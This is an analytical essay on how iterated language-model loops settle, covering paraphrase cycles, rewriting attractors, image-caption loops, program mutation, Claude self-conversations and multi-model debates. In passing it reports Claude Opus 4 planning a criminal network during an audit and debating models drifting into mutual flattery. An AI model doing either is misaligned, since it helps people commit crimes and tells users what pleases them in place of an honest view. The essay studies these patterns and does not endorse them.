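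Even if detailed balance is common, it does not support Song and colleagues' suggestion that the potential reflects how far a state seems to the model to be from its goal, and that models learn such potentials instead of rules and strategies. A machine that draws every word from the same list with fixed probabilities, whatever its prompt, satisfies detailed balance perfectly. Its potential is lower for words that it draws more often. The chain of learners who sample from a posterior satisfies the condition too, with low potential for hypotheses that are likely under the prior. A tendency to move toward lower potential can therefore be a tendency toward familiar outputs. Song and colleagues note that the formulas their agent preferred did not necessarily fit the data better.

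### Convergence that ignores the question

A machine that always answers "library" is the extreme case. It converges in one step from any start and returns to the same answer after any disturbance, so it scores higher than every useful procedure on any measure of stability alone, even though its answer contains no information about the town.

Looped networks repeatedly update an internal state instead of a text. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) points out that it is easy to make such a network always converge, by having every step bring different states closer together, but it will then give the same output for every input. Labovich studied a remedy called recall, which supplies the original input again at every step. Without recall, the input can only select among end points that the network has already fixed. On the harder chess, sudoku and running-total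 problems, networks without recall never came close to the accuracy of those with it.

The rule for finding the square root of 2 works because it has something like recall, in that it uses the number 2 at every step. The effect of the first guess fades as the steps repeat. Replacing 2 with 3 in the rule changes the result to 1.732. A good loop should likewise keep using the question while the effect of its first guess fades.

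The light puzzles of Ren and colleagues show the same problem in text. When each step passed on only newly written examples, the four models' final rules explained an average of between 4.8 and 6.4 of the eight original examples, depending on the model. When an outside program checked each rule against the original examples, the averages rose to between 6.5 and 7.7.

In the town loop under the replace rule, a fact that appears only in the first prompt stays in later prompts only if every plan repeats it. If the first prompt mentions that the town already has three libraries, a one-sentence plan may drop that fact at the second step. The operator can keep it in every prompt by putting it in the fixed text, then compare the result with a loop that lacks that sentence. If both loops end on a new library, the agreement between their last ten plans is not a reason to build one.

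## Measuring whether a loop has settled, on loops that rewrite a text

Whether a loop has settled depends on how you measure the difference between two outputs, which outputs you compare, and how long the loop runs. Loops that rewrite a text are a good test of the measurements because their instructions usually ask for new wording with the same meaning, so you know in advance what should stay fixed. Researchers have run such loops on sentences, paragraphs, pictures and small computer programs.

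### Distances and lags

Edit distance compares the wording of two texts. The most common version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a number from 0, for identical texts, to 1. "Repair the roof of the public library" and "Fix the roof of the public library" differ in one word out of seven, so their word-level distance is 0.14.

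Embedding distance is an attempt to compare meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors u and v, the cosine distance is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine distance is 0 if two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. A small change in wording can make a large change in meaning, and the reverse is also true. Adding "never" to "The library should open on Sundays" reverses its meaning. "Fix the roof" and "Mend the leak overhead" mean much the same, though the only word they share is "the".

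The observer also has to choose which outputs to compare. Comparing each output with the one before it, at a lag of one step, can give the wrong answer. Suppose the fixed text of the town loop now asks the model to reword the plan, and the loop produces the six outputs below. The distances are edit distances in words.

| Step | Output | One step back | Two steps back | Three steps back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
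| 1 | Our town should patch the leaky library roof. | – | – | – |
| 2 | The council must repair the ageing library roof. | 0.63 | – | – |
| 3 | The town should mend the old library roof. | 0.50 | 0.38 | – |
| 4 | The council must fix the ageing library roof. | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 5 | The town should mend the old library roof. | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | The council must fix the ageing library roof. | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

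Consecutive outputs differ in half their words to the end, so the loop looks as unsettled at step 6 as at step 3 if we measure only at lag one. The lag-two distance falls to zero because the loop is alternating between two sentences. All three columns would contain zeros if the loop had stopped on one sentence, but only the last would if it had a three-step cycle. If the distances kept growing with the lag, the text would be drifting.

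### Fifteen rounds of paraphrasing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same alternation in real loops in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They collected 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs by human writers, and 400 Chinese sentences, and had models paraphrase each text 15 times in a row under the replace rule. At each step the model produced ten candidates at temperature 0.6, and the program used the most probable one as the next input.

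They scored the alternation with a number that they call the 2-periodicity degree:

τ = 1 − (1 / (M − 2)) Σᵢ₌₃ᴹ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the paraphrase from round i, M is the number of rounds, and d is the edit distance divided by length. In the town example, the four distances at lag two are 3/8, 1/8, 0 and 0. They average 0.125, so τ is 0.875.

On English sentences, τ was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.72 for Llama3-8B, 0.71 for Mistral-7B and 0.60 for Llama3-70B. Any two paraphrases of a sentence share some words, so even a loop that produced a fresh paraphrase every time would score above zero. Wang and colleagues give 0.68 as the edit distance of a direct paraphrase, which suggests that such a loop would score roughly 0.32. All six values are well above that.

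A loop that repeats one sentence forever also has a τ of 1, so a high score does not by itself show that a loop alternates. To test for alternation, Wang and colleagues compared every output with every other and found that the even-numbered paraphrases formed one cluster and the odd-numbered ones another.

One of the paper's examples is a paragraph in praise of Australia. Among the first seven paraphrases, the odd-numbered ones mention "fair compensation" and "stunning landscapes", and the even-numbered ones "fair pay" and "breathtaking landscapes". The meaning also changes. The original ends by calling Australia the best country in the world, but from the third paraphrase on it is only "one of" the finest, or most remarkable, places. The formula for τ counts this change only as a few different words, so a loop can score highly even if it loses the author's point.

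The models' perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about a text, also fell over the rounds. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 100%, and 2 if the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. In one set of runs on paragraphs it was 1.19, which corresponds to a typical probability of 84% per token. As perplexity fell, the ten candidates at each step became more alike.

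Wang and colleagues also measured reverse perplexity, which is lower when the model is more likely to produce the previous text as a paraphrase of the current one. It was very high at first, because a person had written the original text and the model would not have phrased it that way. Within a few rounds it fell almost to the level of the forward perplexity, which means the model was about as likely to produce the previous text from the current one as the current one from the previous.

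### Why paraphrasing leads to cycles

Wang and colleagues say the cycles occur because paraphrasing is invertible. If one sentence is a paraphrase of another, the second is also a paraphrase of the first, so the wording from two steps ago is always a valid output. A simple model shows why the loop is likely to return to it. Suppose that a language model ranks all the wordings of a sentence in the same order whatever its input, and outputs the highest-ranked one that differs from the input. For any input except the top wording, A, it outputs A. When the input is A, it outputs the runner-up, B, so the loop alternates between the two.

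The cycle does not require memory of earlier outputs, because under the replace rule the model generates the old wording anew each time.

The same reasoning predicts a three-step cycle if the prompt also includes the previous paraphrase and the model has to avoid both texts. After A and B, the model must produce C, the third-ranked wording, before it can return to A. Wang and colleagues observed this three-step cycle when they added the previous paraphrase to the prompt. An operator who shows the model its recent outputs to get more variety may therefore get only a longer cycle.

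Other rewriting tasks gave similar scores. On paragraphs, τ was 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.83 for simplifying, 0.86 for polishing, 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style, and 0.87 for translating between English and Chinese. These scores reflect different kinds of behaviour. The translation and style loops alternate between two instructions, so their outputs have to alternate too. The translation score shows that a round trip through Chinese soon leaves the English text almost unchanged. Polishing has no obvious inverse, and the loop never asks for one, so a high τ there could also come from the model finding nothing left to improve.

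### Attempts to break the cycle

The cycle persisted through most of the changes that Wang and colleagues tried, including choosing one of four differently worded instructions at random for each step and having four models from three developers take turns. They conclude that the wordings in the cycle are a statistical optimum that many models share. As further evidence, they report that Llama3-8B assigned steadily higher probabilities to other models' paraphrases as the loop continued.

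Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the outputs differ more but did not remove the alternation, and at higher temperatures the text turned to nonsense. This test is weaker if the program still passed on the most probable of ten candidates, its default, because that choice cancels much of the added randomness. When the program chose among the candidates at random, the cycle weakened and the paraphrases lost little meaning, and Wang and colleagues recommend this method. Choosing the least probable candidate weakened the cycle further, but the paraphrases strayed from the original. The selection rule is part of the scaffold, so some of the periodicity in the main results comes from the scaffold rather than from the models.

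A long instruction that asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure reduced τ from 0.80 to 0.67. Editing 5% of the text after every step reduced τ from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits replaced words with synonyms, to 0.66 when they were random insertions and deletions, and to 0.62 when they swapped words. The last two figures may exaggerate the effect on the model, because the distances may include the edits themselves. If so, two otherwise identical outputs with separate 5% edits would differ by up to about 10%, which would account for most of the drop. The synonym result is easier to interpret, since the model mostly undid or absorbed the changes.

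### Whether different starts lead to the same place

Each of these paraphrasing loops kept to its own sentence, so the loops settled without converging on one another. Testing whether a loop's final text depends on its starting text requires running the loop from many different texts and comparing the final ones. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) did this with 20 human-written texts taken from scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Six models each processed every text for 50 steps, five times under each of three instructions: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it.

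The study measured four properties of each output. A classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and a word list scored positivity from −1 to 1. Difficulty was an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and word length, and length was the number of characters.

For each combination of model, instruction and property, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

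final = I + s × initial

The slope s is the fraction of the original difference between texts that remains after 50 steps. If the same line describes every later set of 50 steps, the values approach the number that the line leaves unchanged, I / (1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this number the position of the attractor, and 1 − s its strength. Suppose I is 0.6 and s is 0.2 for positivity. A text that starts at −0.8 ends at 0.44, and one that starts at 0.8 ends at 0.76. The position is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, and the strength is 0.8. Perez and colleagues checked the method by estimating positions from the first ten steps and comparing them with the outputs at step 50, though they judged the match by eye.

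The more open instructions produced stronger attractors. Attractor strength was between 0.22 and 0.42 higher for continuing a text than for rephrasing it (95% credible interval), with writing from inspiration in between. In one example, GPT-3.5 started from a furious comment by a veteran to someone who had mocked his service. After fifty steps, continuing had turned the comment into a eulogy for a beloved friend, and writing from inspiration had turned it into an essay on authentic relationships. Rephrasing kept the quarrel but made the tone polite, and it changed the veteran's statement that the two were never friends into an announcement that their friendship was over.

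Part of the difference between the instructions comes from the memory rule. A model that continues a text normally outputs only the new part, so the veteran's comment was no longer in the prompt at the second step. Perez and colleagues ran a better comparison with Llama3-8B by keeping the task the same and asking for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". The attractors again became stronger as the instruction allowed more change, except for length, which a request for radical changes does not obviously affect.

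The word "strength" can mislead, because a slope near zero shows only that the start no longer matters. This is also true of the two-topic chain, so it would have a strength of almost 1 although it never stops switching topics. The position can be just as misleading when scores cluster around two values, as the positivity scores did with the two Llama models. If half of all chains end at −0.9 and half at 0.9, whatever their start, the line puts the attractor at 0, where no chain ended up. A plot of the final values would show this.

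Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractor, at a value close to zero. But nearly any civil text scores close to zero, including the eulogy and the essay on relationships, so chains can converge fully in toxicity even when their subjects have nothing in common. The first step also does not reliably predict later ones. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

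### Pictures and captions

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) looked for convergence of subject matter. In their loops, one model drew a picture from a description, another described the picture, and the new description became the next prompt. They used a search algorithm to find 100 starting descriptions as different from one another as possible. They ran each description at seven temperatures for 100 rounds, which gave 700 trajectories.

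One run began with a prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents while trying to sell a fragile peace deal. The pictures went from a man in front of a newspaper to people reading in a library, and then to a luxurious red room. The loop lost the fragile peace deal almost immediately, because a picture can't easily show that a deal is fragile. The later changes are more informative, because a library is easy both to draw and to describe.

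After 100 rounds, the descriptions were at an embedding distance of 0.85 to 0.87 from their starting points, almost as far as unrelated starting descriptions were from each other (about 0.90 on average). The distance between successive descriptions levelled off after about 20 rounds, at 0.13 for the lowest temperatures and 0.22 for the highest. A loop that kept changing indefinitely at a constant rate could produce the same plot, so this distance alone can't establish whether a loop has settled.

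The end points are evidence that the loops did not wander. Hintze and colleagues grouped the 700 final descriptions using a standard clustering method, which found 12 motifs, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors, city streets at night, and sport. When they analysed each temperature separately, they found between 14 and 20 groups. They conclude that the temperatures share the same motifs, because new motifs at each temperature should have made the pooled number larger.

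The figure of 12 is approximate, because the analyst chooses the number of groups by adding more until another one no longer improves the fit by much. The method divides any collection of texts into groups, so it would have found some among the 100 starting descriptions too. The pictures are better evidence of convergence, since the same lighthouses and cathedrals recur at every temperature. But the pictures also include food and sport, so the abstract's description of them as "nearly identical" is too strong.

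Hintze and colleagues think the motifs reflect the photographs in the models' training data. The fixed text probably contributed too, because at every round it included a request for a description "in vivid, artistic terms" of no more than 50 words, which suits a storm around a lighthouse better than a car park. In 640 further runs with four image generators and four describing models, the choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how far the text moved per step, and the choice of image generator explained 0.2%.

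A loop that appears settled may still change later, so it is unclear how many rounds a test needs. In a few runs of 1,000 rounds, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another motif several hundred rounds later, according to Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, which reproduces the publisher's press release. Hintze and colleagues did not study these long runs systematically.

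As with the two-topic chain, a short run can easily miss such a switch, but an observer can still estimate how rare switches must be. If a loop has stayed in one place for n steps, its chance of leaving could still be as high as about 3/n per step (at the usual 5% level). Eighty steps without a switch therefore rule out only an average stay shorter than about 27 steps. Ten such runs of 80 steps each are much more informative, because their steps can be added together, provided that the runs have the same chance of leaving.

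### Exact programs and their skeletons

Some of these measurements are easier with programs, because it is clear whether two programs are identical. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) gave a model a short program that steers an agent around a grid and asked for a mutated version, 300 times in a row. Evolutionary search systems generate candidates this way and keep the best. But this loop kept every valid program, so any convergence had to come from the model and its prompt rather than from selection.

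Gurkan and colleagues counted how many different programs each chain produced, and how many different skeletons, which keep a program's structure but replace details such as "turn left" or "is there a wall ahead?" with blanks. They ran 150 chains on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 versions of the instruction and three starting programs. 71% of the chains produced fewer than 100 different programs, and 87% produced fewer than 20 different skeletons. A conventional mutation method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 270 different programs and 143 different skeletons.

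That method makes larger changes than an instruction such as "Produce a slightly altered version of the given program" calls for, so some of the gap is to be expected. But small changes alone cannot explain the most extreme chains. Starting from the smallest program, the loop with this instruction produced only four different programs in 300 steps. The skeleton of that starting program can be filled in about two billion ways, based on a count of its blanks, so even a random walk that changed one detail at a time would hardly ever have returned to the same program.

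The starting program made a great difference for this instruction. With the largest one, the loop produced 221 programs but only five skeletons. A large program has more details to swap, so counting exact programs made the loop look exploratory even though their structure hardly changed. Gurkan and colleagues describe the effect of program size as modest, which is fair for the 50 instructions as a whole, but testing this instruction on only one of the two starting programs would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

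They then ran four of the instructions 30 times each, starting from the medium-sized program. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 52 programs and 1.7 skeletons. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 269 programs and 140 skeletons, almost the same as random mutation. The same model can therefore converge or explore depending on one sentence, which makes it hard to accept their suggestion that convergence is intrinsic to mutation by language models. Convergence was still the usual outcome, and they could not predict from the wording which instructions would avoid it. The repeats also show that relying on one run is risky, since the "exploratory" instruction had produced only 162 programs from the same start in the original set.

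Seven models differed even more widely, from six programs and one skeleton for Claude Sonnet 4 to 301 programs and 225 skeletons for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning. Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per instruction, so the extremes are less certain than the averages above.

The typical chain alternated between two programs, or stayed on one, for dozens of steps, then jumped to a very different program and became stuck again, rather than converging gradually on a single program. Averages over many chains smooth out these jumps, but a grid comparing every pair of outputs from one chain shows them. The grid has a chequered pattern where the chain alternates and a solid block where it stays on one program.

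### Stable gist and stable wording

Ordinary prose has no exact skeleton, so separating what stays from what changes takes more judgement. An informal trial in a programmer's blog post, *System Instruction Fixed Point* (2025), shows the problem. The blogger started with a 14-word instruction: "You are a world class prompt engineer. You write succinct prompts that are thorough." The model received this both as its standing instruction and as the text to improve, and each improved version replaced both copies.

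After a few rounds the loop "quasi-converged", in the blogger's phrase. Every new version restated the same basic instructions in different words. The blogger ran the loop several times from the same 14 words, and the final versions differed slightly. The post shows the one the blogger calls the most ridiculous, which runs to several hundred words and has four "foundational, non-negotiable pillars" and nine "strategic directives".

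This loop would probably not count as settled by edit distance, but it might by embedding distance. The blogger measured neither and judged the gist by reading. It would be more careful to list the directives in each output and count how many survive to the next. If all nine are still there ten rounds later, the gist is stable even if the wording has changed. The list would also show what was lost, such as the original's requirement that prompts be succinct, which is missing from the final version.

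### Small distances that have other causes

Outputs can be close together for reasons unrelated to repetition. The embedding model that both Wang and colleagues and Hintze and colleagues used, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, by default discards everything after roughly the first 190 words, so two versions of the blogger's instruction that differed only after that point would have a distance of zero. A length limit can also bring outputs closer together, because a 50-word description has room for only the main subject of a picture. Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that their limit may have strengthened the convergence. They also found that embedding distances between long texts are not comparable with those between short ones, so an observer can't use them to test whether a longer limit reduces convergence.

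Shared templates also shrink the measured distance between outputs. If every output opens with the same nine words, such as "Here is a better plan for the town's money", and then gives a nine-word plan, two outputs whose plans share no words have an edit distance of 0.5 instead of 1. Numbered lists and standard headings have the same effect on a larger scale. To correct for this, researchers can remove the template before measuring, or measure it separately, as Gurkan and colleagues did with skeletons.

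Finally, the prompt may fix the topic. Every output of the town loop is about spending money in a town, because the same fixed text is in the prompt at every step. The last outputs of 20 runs will therefore have small embedding distances between them even if looping has not brought them closer together. Those distances should be compared with the distances between the first outputs of the same runs, which had the same fixed text but only one pass through the model. If the plans are as far apart at step 50 as they were at step 1, the runs have not converged on one another, even if the plans look similar.

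## Where models settle when they talk to themselves

In a rewriting loop, the instructions determine most of what should happen, because a paraphrase has to keep the meaning of its source. A conversation between two copies of a model has far fewer constraints. The opening usually names no subject, so the subject and style the copies settle on must come from the model, the format of the conversation, or chance.

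### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

The best-known example involves Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. In the model's system card, a report on the tests done before release, Anthropic describes having two copies talk to each other, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in a poetic or spiritual style. By turn 30, most of the conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or messages containing only blank space. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and writes that it did not intentionally train the model to do this.

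The 90–100% figure applies only to the talk about consciousness. For the spiritual stage, the card gives no percentage, just the word "most". Later accounts sometimes merge the two. For example, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the conversations went through the whole sequence.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. The word "consciousness" came up in every conversation, 96 times on average, or about three times a turn. The emoji averages are less reliable. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but it appeared in only 33 conversations, and one of them had 2,725 uses, about 91% of the total.

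The spiritual stage depended heavily on whether the copies could end the conversation. When they could, they did so after about seven turns, usually once they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, and they rarely reached the spiritual stage. In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview in Asterisk, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman similarly says that the copies reach a natural stopping point, become grateful for the discussion, and then drift into bliss. The 30-turn runs continued for about 23 turns past the point where the copies would otherwise have stopped. People made to continue a finished conversation for that long might also run out of sensible things to say.

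Opus 4 also reached the spiritual state without an open invitation. In automated tests of its behaviour, an auditor gave the model a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one, and the model reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions. In one, Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with cryptocurrency payments and dead drops, and ended with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open." Anthropic had seen no other comparable state in these tests.

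It is hard to know how much the auditor contributed. In another test in the same card, the auditor was based on a Claude model. If that was also true here, both sides may have shared the tendency, which would make these tests closer to self-conversations than they appear. Repeating them with an auditor based on another company's model would show whether Opus 4 still ends up in the same state when its partner doesn't share the tendency.

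Anthropic also showed Opus 4 the transcripts and asked what it made of them. Its reply expressed wonder and recommended that such conversations continue, but this adds little because the transcripts are full of the same enthusiasm. The card also includes a more useful outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare. Eleos interviewed the model and found that small changes in the prompt could lead it either to claim to be a person or to dismiss the idea. If a model adopts its partner's framing this easily, a conversation between two copies of it is likely to escalate.

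### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model released only to a limited set of partners for cyber defence. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of the results, covers seven Claude models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. Each conversation opened with a variation on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Most of the percentages are approximate.

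| Model | Most common topic | Notable ending |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
| Opus 4 | Consciousness (35%) | – |
| Opus 4.1 | – | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | Single emojis (65%) |
| Opus 4.6 | Performativity (46%) | Single emojis (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emojis (66%) |
| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to end (55%) |

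"Performativity" here means whether a speaker's words are sincere or a performance. The difference between the 35% figure for Opus 4 and the 90–100% in the original card does not show that the model changed, because the openings were different and a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as its main topic.

According to the summary, the bliss ending disappears entirely from the 4.5 generation onward. This result depends partly on how the summary categorizes endings. It defines bliss by affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and counts conversations that dwindle to single emojis separately, whereas the original card included emoji and silence in the bliss pattern. The newer models no longer used cosmic language, but most of their conversations still shrank to almost nothing.

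Mythos Preview usually kept writing coherent sentences. One copy typically began by raising its uncertainty about its own experience and asking the other for an unrehearsed answer. The two might then write something together, such as a sonnet about recursion. Later they thanked each other, tried to finish, and spent the remaining turns discussing why they could not. The subject varied between Claude models, but the trouble with ending the conversation persisted. The scaffold probably causes much of that trouble, because it requires a reply to every goodbye. The subject more likely comes from the model, since Anthropic used similar openings for all seven models.

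### Models from other companies

An informal experiment from early 2026 compared models from several companies. Two copies of each model talked to each other for 30 turns, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five open-ended opening prompts, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" The experimenter read the conversations and judged that each model settled in roughly the same way whichever opening prompt was used.

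When copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 talked to each other, they drew up frameworks and procedures and revised them through numbered versions. In one conversation they produced a "Growth Contract", a template for planning a career, and each copy asked the other for details of its job so that it could tailor the plan. Another conversation opened with a request to talk about climbing. The copies soon moved on to how gyms grade their routes, then to scripts for defusing arguments about grades. They ended by repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" to each other.

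The format helps explain this, because both copies had instructions to be assistants and neither had a user to assist. Each offered the other advice and asked the questions an assistant would ask a client. Not every model built frameworks, however. xAI's Grok drifted into word salad, and Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less often than the others. In one conversation, two copies of Opus 4.5 discussed whether their modesty was a way of avoiding the question, agreed to stop, and exchanged several blank messages. One then called trading silence "the recursive loop in its final form".

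The experimenter also paired a Claude Sonnet model with Grok. The two invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote vows and a ritual in its honour. After several turns, Claude wrote that they were repeating their own outputs and suggested ending the conversation, and Grok agreed. They then sent each other "Synchroil rests" until the run finished. A model can evidently describe the loop it is in without getting out of it, at least when the program keeps prompting it for another message.

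Szeider's agents, which had no task or conversation partner, showed a similar split. OpenAI's models built things, while Claude turned to philosophy. Because the two experiments used different memory rules and fixed texts, their agreement is better evidence of model-specific tendencies than another batch of self-conversations would be. But both experiments were small, and they tested different versions of the models.

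### Twenty-turn debates

Ko and Geiping measured where conversations end instead of judging by reading them. They had models debate 20 topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon GO, for 20 turns each. The fixed text placed the two speakers in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and gave one a reason to support a proposal and the other a reason to oppose it. The speakers were copies of one model in self-play and different models in mixed play.

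Ko and Geiping embedded each response and subtracted the average vector for its topic, so that responses would not cluster just because they were about the same topic, such as school uniforms. In self-play, the models' responses started close together, but over the turns each model's responses moved toward a separate region. Ko and Geiping call a model's final response on a topic its endpoint.

To test whether these regions are distinct, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score for each of eight models. The score is the average squared distance between the model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance between the model's endpoints and their own centre. Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour's. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Google's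 Gemini Flash.

But this score cannot be lower than 1. Let W be the spread of the model's own endpoints (the second average above), V the spread of the other model's endpoints, and D the distance between the two centres. Then

score = (W + V + D²) / W = 1 + (V + D²) / W

Two identical clouds of points would score 2, because they have the same spread and the same centre. Half of the eight models score lower. Gemini Flash scores 4.08, but it would score 2.99 even if it had the same centre as its nearest neighbour, GPT-4o mini, because GPT-4o mini's endpoints are about twice as spread out as Gemini Flash's. For Nemotron, W is 0.375 and D² is only 0.115, so its neighbour's centre is closer to Nemotron's centre than Nemotron's own endpoints typically are.

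A second test in the paper is more convincing. A silhouette score compares how close each point is to its own group and to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a two-dimensional projection, grouping the endpoints by model gave a score of 0.066. When Ko and Geiping shuffled the labels 1,000 times, the shuffled labels almost never gave a score like this. The choice of model therefore detectably affects where a debate ends, but a score so close to zero means that the models' regions overlap a great deal. Grouping by topic gave −0.032, which is unsurprising because the researchers had already subtracted each topic's average.

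The regions are also broad. For five of the eight models, responses to different topics were farther apart at the final turn than at the first, so those models were not converging on a single endpoint, such as a repeated mantra, regardless of topic.

Ko and Geiping checked whether the debate roles or the random draws caused the pattern. They ran self-play with both speakers in the neutral role of "discussant", and the models still moved to separate regions. They also repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, and the repeats ended in similar places. Both checks rely on looking at plots, but they count against the simplest alternative explanation, that arguing for and against a proposal produced the differences.

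#### When different models debate

Ko and Geiping measured how much closer two models' endpoints were in mixed play than in self-play. A contraction of 0% means the distance did not change, and 100% means the endpoints coincided. The average over 17 pairings was 23.6%. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano had the largest contraction, at 68%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly farther apart than in self-play. The researchers compared endpoints topic by topic because averaging each model's endpoints over all topics first would have raised the mean contraction to 44%.

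Some contraction would occur even if neither model changed its habits. In self-play, the two endpoints come from separate conversations, which may have moved on to different aspects of the topic. In mixed play, they come from the same conversation, and the second speaker is answering the first. The average contraction of 23.6% therefore reflects the ordinary relevance of a reply to the message before it, as well as any influence of one model's style on the other's.

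Ko and Geiping scored how far each model moved toward its partner, where 0 means that it stayed at its self-play endpoint and 1 means that it reached its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, at 0.67. Haiku's partners moved toward it more than it moved toward them in all five of its pairings, though with Qwen 3.5 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

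Chance can also make one model seem to pull another towards its own position. If a model's self-play debate happens to end somewhere unusual, another run will probably end closer to the middle, which is often in the partner's direction. Models whose endpoints vary more will therefore seem easier to move. Haiku's endpoints varied more than those of Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini, so chance alone should have made Haiku seem the easier to move in each pair. Instead, Haiku's partners seemed easier to move, which strengthens the case that Haiku influences them. The evidence about GPT-4.1 nano is much weaker, because its endpoints were among the most spread out and it had only one partner, GPT-4o mini.

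Haiku's influence also shows in the text. Ko and Geiping had another model score each response for traits such as flattery and comments on the conversation itself. In self-play, Haiku commented on the conversation far more than any other model did, and its partners did so more when debating Haiku. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two speakers had tested their agreement or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to write the same way. Flattery spread too. By the end of a debate on school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini were exchanging compliments and barely arguing.

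#### Agreement without a shared opinion

Most of the debates became friendlier, even though one speaker had instructions to support the proposal and the other to oppose it. Average agreement with the previous speaker, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last three. The share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%.

The wording also became more repetitive. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap in wording between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85, where 1 would mean identical texts. For Claude and Grok, it reached only about 0.2. The conversations still kept moving away from their opening topic, so someone who measured only the wording might conclude that a debate had settled when it was still drifting.

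After every turn, each model rated its agreement with six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to drift toward neutral answers whichever side they had started on. GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes ended up supporting it, whereas Grok remained strongly supportive throughout. When the speakers had no side to defend, each model settled at its own level, with Grok staying on the supportive side and Haiku below the midpoint. Two models can therefore sound increasingly alike while still disagreeing, so someone using a debate to reach a decision should check the final positions separately from the tone.

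### How small biases could grow

The most popular explanation for the bliss pattern comes from blogger Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025). He suggests that Claude has a slight tendency toward spiritual talk, too weak to notice in an ordinary answer. When two copies talk, each reply builds on the last, so the tendency grows until it takes over the conversation. He traces it to Claude's training as a friendly, compassionate and curious assistant, because he thinks models imitate characters and the one that best fits this description is "kind of a hippie". Bowman says in the Asterisk interview that this account "feels about right".

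A simple formula shows when a small bias can become a large one. Let xₜ be the amount of spiritual talk in message t. Suppose that each reply keeps a share k of the amount in the previous message and adds a fixed amount b of its own:

xₜ₊₁ = b + k xₜ

This has the same form as the line that Perez and colleagues fitted to rewritten texts, so if k is less than 1, the conversation settles at b / (1 − k). That is twice the bias in a single reply to a neutral message when k is 0.5, and 20 times that bias when k is 0.95. Starting from zero, a conversation with k at 0.95 would reach about 6b after seven turns and 16b after 30. The amplification therefore depends more on how closely each copy mirrors the other than on how strong the bias is.

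The explanation leads to several predictions that fit the evidence. Short conversations should be milder than long ones, and Opus 4's were milder when it could stop after about seven turns. A task should weaken the tendency because it keeps bringing in other material, and Opus 4 reached the spiritual state less often in the automated tests than in open conversation. Partners with different biases should pull each other toward a mixture, as many did in Ko and Geiping's study. The explanation would also account for Haiku's stronger influence if Haiku mirrored its partners less than they mirrored it.

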